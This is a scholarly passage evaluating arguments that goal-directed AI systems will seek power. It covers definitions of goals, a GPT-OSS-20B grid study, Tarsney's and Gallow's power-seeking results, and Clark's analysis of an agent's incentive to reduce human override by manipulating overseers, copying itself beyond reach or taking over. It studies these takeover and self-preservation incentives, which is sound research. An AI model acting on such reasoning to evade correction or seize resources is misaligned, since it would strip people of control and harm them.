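The two definitions classify trees differently, because Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as following rules of thumb that evolution selected. They could also classify some AI systems differently. A network might learn to recognize good moves in many situations, and so steer reliably toward winning, without comparing options. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that push toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that internal search makes such objectives likely. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Neither defenders nor critics of the argument can therefore assume that a system is harmless just because it doesn't search.

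### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defines a system as really having beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by assuming that it has them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares this with two other ways of predicting what something will do. A cook uses rough physics to predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone looking at an alarm clock relies on its design to predict that it will ring at the set time. With people, we usually take the "intentional stance": we treat them as rational, work out what they ought to believe and want, and predict that they will act accordingly.

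A chess computer has a goal under this definition, because assuming that it wants to win helps us predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. A pot on a burner doesn't, because assuming that it wants something doesn't help the cook predict what it will do. But Dennett applies the intentional stance very widely, to thermostats, clams, apple trees and even lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. Whether the definition excludes rocks depends on how much successful prediction it requires.

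MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start from a utility function that the system might be pursuing. For each level of expected utility that it could reach, they construct a policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies are models of more and less competent pursuers of the goal, with no other assumptions about how they behave. The researchers then find the model that best predicts what the system actually does, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing. For a single decision among n options:

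MEG = the maximum, over the model policies m, of E[ln m(d) − ln(1/n)]

Here d is the option the system chooses, m(d) is the probability the model assigns to that option in the circumstances, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

A mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80 percent, so the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a coin toss, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. Any system scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect, so a stone near the cheese does not count as pursuing it.

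Shah's construction, which gives every system the goal of doing whatever it does, becomes possible again if the utility function can refer to the system's own actions. Every policy without randomness can then get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting researchers measure goals against other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goals against the text it produces would not be very informative. We would have to measure them against the text's effects instead.

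A high score is also evidence only about situations in which someone has observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings. Arguments for catastrophe are about situations that have not yet arisen, such as an AI system's first real opportunity to escape human control. Under a definition based on prediction, these arguments therefore need the extra premise that the goal that predicts the system's behaviour now will still predict it then.

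### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they behave if their actions had different effects. This excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by the result, the rock could hardly do better at stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

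Their example is a mouse on ice that goes the way it chooses 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. The cheese has a 90 percent chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. If it chooses left, the chance is 30 percent. Suppose an experimenter then starts putting the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time. The mouse is an agent if it learns of the change and begins to choose left, but if it keeps choosing right, it was not heading for the cheese in the relevant sense, even if it used to get it most of the time.

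People pass this test easily, since we can tell them that something has changed. A thermostat fails it, because if someone converts the heater into a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. Similarly, they say that for most systems that learn by trial and error, the training process is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

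If the agent is a machine together with the company that trains it, the argument about catastrophe faces a difficulty, because part of the agent is human. If such an agent sought power, that would be worrying for other reasons, but it would not be a machine escaping from its makers. Under this definition, anyone arguing that a machine would escape has to show that it would adapt on its own after leaving the company's control.

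Both of these formal definitions can also blur the line between final and instrumental goals. Kenton and colleagues note that their method labels each variable relative to the others in the model. If a researcher records where the mouse goes but leaves out the cheese, the method labels the mouse's position as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result. If a system's choices affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. A machine that gathered money only to build a hospital could therefore appear at least as directed toward money as toward the hospital. That would be good evidence of Goal Pursuit, which is about whether agents pursue such means, but it would not show whether the machine would stop once it had enough money to build the hospital.

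### A thermostat, a chess engine and a language-model agent

The table applies all five definitions to three systems. The chess engine compares possible moves by looking ahead and scoring the resulting positions. The language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, and its task is to fix a bug in a program. Dennett himself discusses thermostats and chess computers, and the thermostat entry in the last row comes from Kenton and colleagues. The other entries follow from the wording of the definitions.

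| Definition | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers into a small target set from many starting points | Yes, weakly: the room returns to its set temperature after someone opens a window | Yes, within the game: it wins from many positions against weaker players | Yes, if it keeps working toward a repaired program after its first attempts fail |
| Searches internally, using an objective it represents | No | Yes | Unknown: the network may or may not have learned to search |
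| Easy to predict by assuming beliefs and desires | Yes, but only for one kind of behaviour | Yes | Yes, to the extent that "it wants to repair the program" predicts its steps |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Above zero for room temperature, but at most 0.69 for each on-or-off decision | High for winning, because each move is a choice among many options | Measurable for whether the program works, but uninformative for the text it writes |
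| Would act differently if its actions had different effects | No, unless we include its designers | Yes, if someone gives it the new rules | Often, if it can read about the change or see its results |

The chess engine has a goal under every definition, so a definition that excluded it would be suspect. The thermostat is a borderline case, which a reasonable definition may include or exclude. Whether the language-model agent has a goal depends mostly on facts about the particular agent, which people would have to discover by experiment.

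### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that no experiment could settle such questions objectively. Several of its objections to behavioural measures are puzzles about MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so we can't tell whether the black hole was its goal. MacDermott and colleagues' rule that a system scores 0 for what it can't affect seems to deal with both cases. The paper replies that when there is no cheese, 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally directed toward cheese, and that in the black hole case the answer depends on how one models the mouse's choices. These are problems for the wording of the measure more than for the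 idea behind it, and the paper says that such problems could easily be addressed.

It is much harder to say exactly what the goal is, because behaviour that fits one description of a goal generally also fits a more detailed one. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. MacDermott and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulated grid, where they scored the evidence that a policy was pursuing a goal. When they widened the target area from one square to three, the score of the best policy for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because an easier goal provides less evidence that a system is pursuing it. But when they looked for whichever goal best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed close to 34. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so it behaved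 as if only those were its target.

The robustness claim may depend on details of an agent's goal that its past behavior doesn't settle. For example, "repair the program" and "repair the program without touching anything else" could both fit everything a language-model agent has done so far. Taking over another computer might help with the first goal but would violate the second.

Behavioural measures are also hard to apply when agents interact, as real AI systems constantly do with people and other AI systems. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one walks away, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on its model of the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

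One objection to measures based on a system's inner workings is that systems with different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. The goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse might be searching for cheese even though it internally represents only something yellow. One paper tested such a measure by training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then training a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and the paper concludes that goals are not directly encoded in a network. This is weak evidence about agents, because sorting data points into classes hardly counts as pursuing a goal. Failing to read the task from raw weights also doesn't rule out reading something from a network while it is running.

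If the paper is right, no measurement will show that one definition of "goal" is the true one, which is a good reason to test the argument under several. The danger still isn't a matter of opinion, because two people could disagree about whether a machine had a goal and agree that it had copied itself onto another computer. The paper recommends putting systems into realistic simulations and observing how their behaviour develops, without first deciding what their goals are.

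### A language model seen from outside and inside

Measures that are not fully objective can still be useful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural and representational measures to study GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

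In open grids, every move the model made was one that a perfect player might have made, compared with 66.6 percent of its moves in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the map.

The researchers then added a key and a locked door. When the door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Another layout had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up that key 67.3 percent of the time.

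The drop from 100 percent to 17 percent is roughly what Kenton and colleagues' definition would require of an agent, since the model mostly stopped fetching the key once the key had no use. A stricter test would change what the moves do, for example by making "left" mean "right", and tell the model about the change. The remaining 17 percent is harder to classify. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The model was not maximizing anything the researchers had asked for in those cases, but it still went for the key.

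The researchers trained a small neural network to decode, from the model's internal activity, what the model represented as being in each square. This network identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. A simpler, linear method identified only 39.1 percent on 11 by 11 grids, where the network did best. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, and 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid made sense on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

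That conclusion calls for caution. Some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. At every grid size, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, though the researchers attribute this to their method, which had to pick a single square for the goal even when the model represented its location vaguely. When they edited the model's internal activity to move the goal, its behaviour changed only if they edited all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. They do not claim to have shown that the decoded map causes the moves.

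The study shows that people can apply both kinds of definition to a real language model, and that the results can differ. A model can fail at a task while acting sensibly given what it represents, and judging it only by its results would then understate how much of a goal it has. But the study doesn't settle whether the model is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The researchers could predict the model's next move from its internal activity 66.5 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. This is evidence that the model represents its next move, but it could represent that move without having compared several options and chosen the best.

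### Choosing definitions to suit the conclusion

Defenders of the robustness claim can protect it by rejecting every definition that makes it false. Suppose a critic describes a capable system that works hard on each task it receives and lets people switch it off at any time. A defender might reply that this system has no real goal, because anything with a real goal would resist being switched off. The robustness claim would then be true, but only because the defender had made such resistance part of the definition of "goal". It would no longer cover systems that meet only the weaker definitions, which may be the ones companies build.

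The same mistake can be harder to notice when a definition lists several demanding properties. Kenton and colleagues cite an account by Ngo in which a goal-directed system has self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. This reasonably describes one kind of agent and doesn't mention power, but it covers only systems that are already close to the ones people fear. If power-seeking follows from all six properties together, that supports the argument for systems with all six, but doesn't show whether a system with only three would be dangerous.

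Critics can make the opposite mistake by admitting definitions that are too weak. Hubinger and colleagues remark that even a brick arguably has a "behavioral objective", which is to behave like a brick. *Defining optimization* describes a similar move, declaring that a system was optimizing for whatever outcome it reached. Bricks don't seek power, but this is no objection to the robustness claim, because a definition that includes objects like bricks and rocks is too weak to count as reasonable.

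A definition can also pass all four tests and still supply bad counterexamples. The robustness claim is about sufficiently capable AI systems. A thermostat has a goal under some reasonable definitions, but it is too limited to threaten anyone whatever its goal is. To refute the claim, critics need a system that has a goal under a reasonable definition and is capable enough to gain power over people, but would not try to. The system must also be one that someone could plausibly build, not just a logical possibility. Grace's pseudo-agents, which push toward an outcome without maximizing utility, are better candidates than thermostats because nothing in their description prevents them from being highly capable.

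## Agents that maximize expected utility

The argument for catastrophe is most likely to hold for agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent ranks all its options by this one measure, so it turns down extra resources only if taking them would not raise its expected utility. If power-seeking doesn't follow even for these agents, the argument does not hold under every reasonable definition of "goal" and "optimizer."

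Like Tarsney, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) what we could predict about such an agent if we knew nothing about its final goals. They reach different answers, partly because they describe outcomes differently.

### Random goals and degrees of convergence

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy for all the agent's choices gives each outcome a definite probability, and this assignment of probabilities to outcomes is called a lottery. A maximizer values a position in the tree as much as the best lottery it can still reach from there.

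Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by giving it a random utility function, which scores each outcome between 0 and 1. The random process has to meet three conditions. It can't favour any outcome, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely function. It can't rule out any range of utility functions. And it must have zero probability of scoring all outcomes equally, because an agent indifferent to everything would have no goal. If two options tie, the agent picks one at random.

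Suppose the agent must choose between a position with more power and one with less. Power could be a convergent instrumental goal to three different degrees:

- Weak: a random agent is at least as likely to choose more power as to choose less.
- Strict: a random agent is more likely to choose more power.
- Absolute: a random agent chooses more power with probability 1.

Each has to hold for every random process that meets the conditions. Weak convergence predicts little because agents that always tossed a coin would satisfy it.

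### Four definitions of power

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. But one range can be wider than another in several senses, so "power" needs a more precise definition, as "goal" does.

On the simplest definition, inclusion, one set of options gives more power than another if it contains every option in the other set and at least one more. Suppose a machine in one room serves tea or coffee, and a machine in another room serves tea, coffee or juice. The second room gives more power. An agent that likes juice best goes there, and any other agent is indifferent between the rooms and tosses a coin. If no two drinks tie and each is equally likely to be the favorite, the chance of choosing the second room is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. In general, extra lotteries never lower the highest expected utility an agent can reach, and for some utility functions they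 raise it. Power as inclusion is therefore strictly but not absolutely convergent.

Interiority is more demanding, because it requires the position with more power to extend the range of lotteries in every direction. Suppose a machine lets the agent set the probability of each of three drinks, as long as none falls below 20 percent. A more powerful machine lowers the minimum to 10 percent. An agent that cares only about tea can get it 60 percent of the time from the first machine and 80 percent from the second. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three drinks does better with the second machine, because it can take its best lottery from the first and shift a little more probability from a drink it likes less to one it likes more. This kind of power is therefore absolutely convergent.

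These definitions can't compare a room that offers only tea with one that offers coffee or juice, since neither room has all the drinks the other has. Yet the second room seems to give more power. Tarsney captures this by allowing a permutation, which swaps the labels of some outcomes before the comparison. If we swap "tea" and "coffee" in the first room, it offers only coffee, which the second room also offers.

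Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, put in terms of drinks, going up gives the agent tea with probability 1/2 and coffee with probability 1/3. Going down lets it choose between a lottery that gives tea with probability 1/3 and coffee with probability 1/2, and one that gives tea with probability 1/6 and coffee with probability 2/3. All three lotteries give juice with the remaining probability of 1/6. By permuted inclusion, going down gives the agent more power. But the agent goes up if it prefers tea to coffee and down if it prefers coffee to tea, and these preferences are equally likely.

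Permuted interiority does better. Suppose one option gives tea 60 percent of the time, and coffee and juice 20 percent each. The other option swaps the probabilities of tea and coffee, and also lets the agent adjust each probability by up to five percentage points. Many tea drinkers still prefer the option without adjustments, so convergence isn't absolute. But agents that like tea and coffee about equally, and like juice either more or less than both, prefer the option with adjustments. Because of these agents, more agents prefer that option than the other, so convergence is strict.

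| Definition of power | A position gives more power than another if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | It extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It passes the inclusion test after a swap of labels | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | It passes the interiority test after a swap of labels | Strict |

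One could object that such results are true only because of how we define power. Gallow notes that if power means the ability to pursue your ends without incurring costs, then of course it is useful. Free birthday candles are useful in that sense too, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will collect them.

Tarsney accepts that the proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but argues that the results still matter because agents will take risks to gain power. The agent that cares only about tea gets an expected utility of 0.6 from the first drinks machine and 0.8 from the better one. It would accept up to a one-in-four chance of ending up with juice to reach the better machine, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

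The definitions also cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that is destroyed has only one lottery left. If it survives, it could presumably get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can always ignore it. Money and energy may widen an agent's range of lotteries in every direction, though Tarsney regards this as a considerable idealization.

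In real choices, most options close off something that another leaves open. A person who spends ten years acquiring a fortune, for example, can't also spend those years at home with their children. Inclusion and interiority will therefore rarely rank the options.

### Why no ranking of power covers every choice

A complete measure would give every position a number, so that we could always predict which option a random agent was more likely to take. Tarsney proves that no such measure exists unless we assume more about the agent's goals. With three outcomes, consider these options:

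- Option A lets the agent remove one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each.
- Option B lets the agent raise one outcome to probability 3/5, leaving the others with probability 1/5 each.

Suppose an agent assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the other two. Under A it removes the bad outcome and gets an expected utility of 1. Under B the bad outcome still has probability 1/5, so the agent gets 4/5. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/2 from A and 3/5 from B. Agents that are easy to please therefore choose A, while agents that are hard to please choose B.

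Tarsney's conditions don't specify how many outcomes a random agent will like, so either kind of agent could make up almost the whole population. Whichever option a measure ranks higher, some population will nearly always choose the other.

For example, Tarsney considers measuring power by taking the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes, then averaging over all the sets. That probability is 1/2 under A and 3/5 under B for each single outcome, and 1 under A and 4/5 under B for each pair. Including the empty set and the set of all outcomes, the average is about 0.69 for A and 0.65 for B. A gives more power by this measure, but an agent that likes only one outcome would still choose B.

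With stronger assumptions, we can predict which option an agent is likely to choose. If we scale utilities so that the best outcome has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m, then A has expected utility (1 + m)/2 and B has (3 + m)/5, so A is better whenever m is above 1/3. If we draw each outcome's utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then rescale in this way, m is also uniform between 0 and 1, so a random agent chooses A two-thirds of the time. But this prediction depends on how we drew the utilities, which the definition of a maximizer does not specify.

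### Near-absolute power

The incompleteness matters less when an agent could gain power over almost everything. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A maximizer can't do better than absolute power, because it could then choose its favourite outcome. No agent is likely to have absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

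Suppose that taking over would let an agent bring about any outcome with 99 percent reliability. If its favourite outcome has utility 1, success is worth at least 0.99. Whether it should try depends on what happens otherwise:

- If cooperating is worth 0.5 and a failed attempt is worth 0, the agent needs a chance of success above about 51 percent.
- If cooperating is worth 0.95 and failure is worth 0, it needs about 96 percent.
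- If cooperating is worth 0.5 and failure is worth 0.45, because people punish it only lightly, a 10 percent chance is enough.

This matches the exceptions in Tarsney's claim that most maximizers will have reason to seek near-absolute power unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it would greatly reduce their utility. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest has no real chance of near-absolute power, instrumental convergence may predict relatively little. The argument is therefore much stronger for a single system far more capable than everyone else than for one of many similar rivals. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

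An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each defer to any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way, because one person can then get what they want only if the others can't prevent it. People would presumably not give way to a machine whose goal was to replace their cities with computers. But this rivalry depends on the machine's goal conflicting with theirs, which doesn't follow from its being a maximizer.

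Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. Developers might build systems that predictably dislike seeking power, or that would use power well.

### Gallow's random desires

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes the value of having power from the rationality of pursuing it, which depends on the downsides of the attempt and how likely it is to fail.

Defenders of the argument reply that these costs would be lower for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer for costs such as lost time, which matter only to an agent that wants the time for something else. It is weaker for the risk of failure, which falls as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

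Gallow models a superintelligent agent called Sia. The model assigns each possible world, including its whole history, a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. It draws these numbers at random, assuming that each has the same expected value, is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and is independent of any other world's number.

Under these conditions, in a one-off decision between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is taking over a power station and the other is watering a plant. This is because every set of desires that favours one act has an equally likely mirror image that favours the other. In the mirror image, each value above the average becomes one equally far below it.

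The result applies to pairs of acts. When there are three or more acts, some can still be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow finds three such biases.

#### Leaving less to chance

Sia is more likely to choose acts with predictable results. Gallow proves this for the case in which the value of every world comes from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected utility of an act is then also random from our point of view, and its spread is proportional to

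√(P₁² + P₂² + … + Pₙ²)

where each P is the probability that the act leads to a particular world. If an act leads to one world for certain, this is 1. If it could lead to four worlds with equal probability, it is √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2, because good and bad possibilities partly cancel out. Acts with a wider spread are more likely to have the highest expected utility, and also more likely to have the lowest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable about 38 percent of the time and the least predictable about 29 percent.

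#### Keeping its desires

Suppose Sia will soon choose between prizes a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it keeps its present desires, it will get whichever prize it now likes better. If it changes them, it will end up with new desires and prize a. Keeping them is more likely to be the better option by its present desires, because the higher of two random values will probably exceed a third. The chance is 2/3 if all three values come from the same distribution. Gallow expects the same mechanism to favour keeping desires in many other decisions, though *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents tend to preserve their goals.

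#### Having more choices later

Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends once it takes one. The first prize is Sia's favourite only one time in ten, so nine times out of ten it waits. Gallow finds a bias toward more choices both in agents that choose a plan at the start and stick to it and in agents that decide again at each step while predicting their own later decisions.

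The bias toward options that lead to more choices is the closest of the three to power-seeking, but it isn't a bias toward survival. Gallow gives Sia a choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so a Sia that commits to a plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

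### Why the biases fall short of predicting catastrophe

A bias can make an act more likely and still leave it improbable. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. Gallow points out that even if the biases made Sia more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both could be very improbable.

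It also isn't clear that the biases favour harming people. A future without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to eliminate them would depend on how they responded, which is hard to predict. People can threaten Sia's options and might want to change its desires, but they can also create new decisions for it to make and might help it satisfy its desires. Enhancing its own abilities could make Sia's later behaviour less predictable, which counts against doing it.

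A reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that the results about pairs of acts don't settle what Sia would do first. Two complete plans might be equally likely to be the better one, even though almost all the best plans begin by improving technology. Suppose a machine has ten steps to set a dial and can move it up to one notch in either direction at each step, so it can reach 21 positions. If it uses the first step to upgrade itself so that it can move up to ten notches at a time, it can reach 181. If each of these 181 positions is equally likely to be its favourite, there is about an 88 percent chance that it needs the upgrade to reach its favourite.

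The objection is right about first moves, and it fits Gallow's finding that Sia prefers to have more choices later. Gallow replied that plans involving power also leave more to chance, which creates an opposing bias, and it is hard to say which bias would be stronger. In the dial example, nothing is left to chance and the upgrade is clearly favored, but real decisions will often be less clear.

Other readers objected to how Gallow samples Sia's desires. They argued that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly, but in the model, how much Sia values a world is independent of how much she values the same world with one more paperclip. Another reader held that "most goals" is an arbitrary idea, and that the relevant probabilities are those of the goals that training actually produces. That objection applies equally to Tarsney's random agents.

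### Where Tarsney and Gallow disagree

Tarsney and Gallow agree that instrumental convergence contains some truth but doesn't by itself show that AI will be catastrophic. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney counts power among the means that random desires favour, at least where the definitions above can rank the options.

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as an outcome. For Gallow, an outcome includes the choice that led to it. If Sia most wants to calculate the digits of pi, it may dislike interrupting the calculation to take humanity's atoms, even if doing so would let it calculate more digits in the end. Surviving and doing nothing is also a different outcome from being dead, and Sia might prefer either.

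If outcomes record the agent's choices in this way, no two options lead to the same outcome. One option can't offer every lottery that another offers, so inclusion and interiority never rank them. Permuted interiority doesn't rank them either, because no option extends its range toward the outcomes of the others. That leaves permuted inclusion, which is only weakly convergent. Tarsney's strongest findings therefore require an agent that cares mostly or entirely about results rather than how it reaches them.

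Shah's objection to coherence arguments relied on the same point, and to answer it, defenders need evidence that developers will build agents of that kind. But Gallow assumes the opposite, that how much Sia values a result tells us nothing about how much it would value the same result reached another way. That seems extreme, since an agent trained to cure a disease would presumably care a good deal about the cure however it came about.

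### An argument about human override

The argument in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) is meant to hold for every objective that meets certain premises, which would avoid the need for random goals or a definition of "most goals". As long as people can stop or change an AI system, any goal it has may go unfinished. The agent's expected achievement is X − vL, where X is what it would achieve if people never intervened, v is the probability that they do, and L is the average loss to the goal when they do.

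Suppose X is 100 and L is 60. With a 5 percent chance of intervention the agent expects to achieve 97, and with a 10 percent chance it expects 94. All else equal, it would therefore prefer people to be less willing to intervene, whether its goal is proving theorems or making paperclips. Clark acknowledges that this is nearly true by definition once one grants the premises, which exclude many possible agents:

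| Premise | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The agent maximizes expected utility, or nearly does, and has complete preferences | Agents that settle for a good enough result, and agents with incomplete preferences |
| Its goal takes time, and requires it to keep running with the same goal | Goals it can achieve at once, tasks that others can finish for it, and agents that don't plan that far ahead |
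| The goal doesn't itself require that people exist and do well | Goals that are about human flourishing |
| The agent never expects an intervention to correct anything | Agents that are unsure of their objective or expect people to catch their mistakes |
| Interventions set the goal back on average | Interventions that are harmless to the goal |
| The agent understands that people can intervene | Systems that can't model the people overseeing them |
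| People hold a working override, and only their willingness to use it varies | Systems already running beyond anyone's control, and cases where more frequent interventions are also milder |

The premise about correction excludes some expected utility maximizers. Suppose an agent thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and knows that its overseer can tell which. Going ahead regardless has an expected utility of 0. Letting the overseer stop a bad plan has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent has reason to protect the off switch. Clark cites the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for this result, and notes that it depends on the human being reasonably rational. Clark conjectures that agents will usually expect no correction, but concedes that the present evidence is against this.

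Even when the premises hold, wanting people to intervene less doesn't settle what the agent will do about it. Clark compares four responses: accepting the risk, becoming indispensable, influencing the people in charge, and removing or disabling them. The net gain from a response, compared with accepting the risk, is

qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

where q is the probability of success, Δ the gain if it succeeds, c the cost of trying, and p the probability of provoking an intervention that would not otherwise have happened. The last bracket is the loss from that provoked intervention, d′, minus the expected loss the agent faced anyway, d = vL.

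Removing humanity would also deprive the agent of whatever people supply, such as electricity and repairs. If the risk of human intervention lowers its expected utility by 3 and losing those supplies would lower it by 20, then even a takeover that was certain to succeed and used no resources would leave it 17 worse off. This protection weakens as machines become able to maintain themselves. It also doesn't stop an agent from copying itself somewhere people can't reach, or from disabling only the few people who control it.

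Clark argues that a goal of human welfare protects people only partly, for a similar reason. An agent with that goal wouldn't remove humanity, but it might manipulate the people who can override it. Clark estimates that there are roughly 20,000 of them out of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 per million. If the agent adds up everyone's welfare, ruining theirs would reduce the total by only about that fraction, so a larger gain elsewhere would outweigh it. The argument fails if the goal treats people's autonomy as something the agent must not violate, or counts the loss of human control as a harm to everyone. The 20,000 is an order-of-magnitude assumption, and nobody knows how much a real agent could gain by manipulating these people.

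Clark tested whether a machine could work out the incentive for itself by giving eight language models the premises and asking what followed. In 60 of 79 answers, the model concluded that the agent would have a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. This shows that current models can follow the argument, but not that they are inclined to act on it. In an earlier trial, three models did not reach that conclusion because the instructions described the override as outside the agent's control.

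Clark replies to Gallow that this result needs no probability distribution over goals. That is an advantage, but the result gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size. Like Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, it uses only one sense of "goal", so it can't establish the robustness claim.

### Verdict for expected utility maximizers

- Goal Realization holds. More power, in the sense of inclusion or interiority, never makes a goal harder to achieve if it costs nothing and the agent cares only about results. Many real options can't be ranked by power, but near-absolute power would help almost any maximizer.
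- Goal Pursuit holds with added premises. The agent has to care mainly about results, and the gain in power has to outweigh the cost and risk of seeking it. Without these premises, Gallow's biases make some choices more likely than others but don't establish a general tendency to seek survival or resources.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from expected utility maximization alone. It needs an agent with a realistic chance of near-absolute power, whose goals conflict with human control and give too little weight to what people would lose, and whose prospects without a takeover are poor enough to justify the risk. For an agent like that, the classic argument succeeds.

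## Agents that maximize reward, and policies produced by training

Developers train most modern AI systems instead of writing down a utility function for them. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a numerical reward for how well it does. Training adjusts the system to do more of what earned reward, and the result is a policy. A policy that collects as much reward as possible is one kind of expected utility maximizer, but training may produce a policy that doesn't maximize anything. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers proved theorems about power-seeking that covered a gradually wider range of agents.

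### Resources in regions where people live

The earliest theorems concern an ordinary utility maximizer. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into regions. The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It can use resources in a region, and some projects return everything they use and more, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to build them.

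If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, such a project never lowers its total score. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. This is also true for an agent that does care about the region, as long as the resources would add more to its score elsewhere than the region's state could ever change it. Suppose people live in a region whose state can change the agent's total by at most 5 points. If resources from there would add 8 points elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts some.

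Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that a powerful agent would leave Earth alone because using it wasn't worth the effort. They estimate that an average square metre of land holds about 10<sup>8</sup> joules of chemical energy in living matter and receives about 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day. Their agent would trade with people only while it gained more from trading than from taking their resources.

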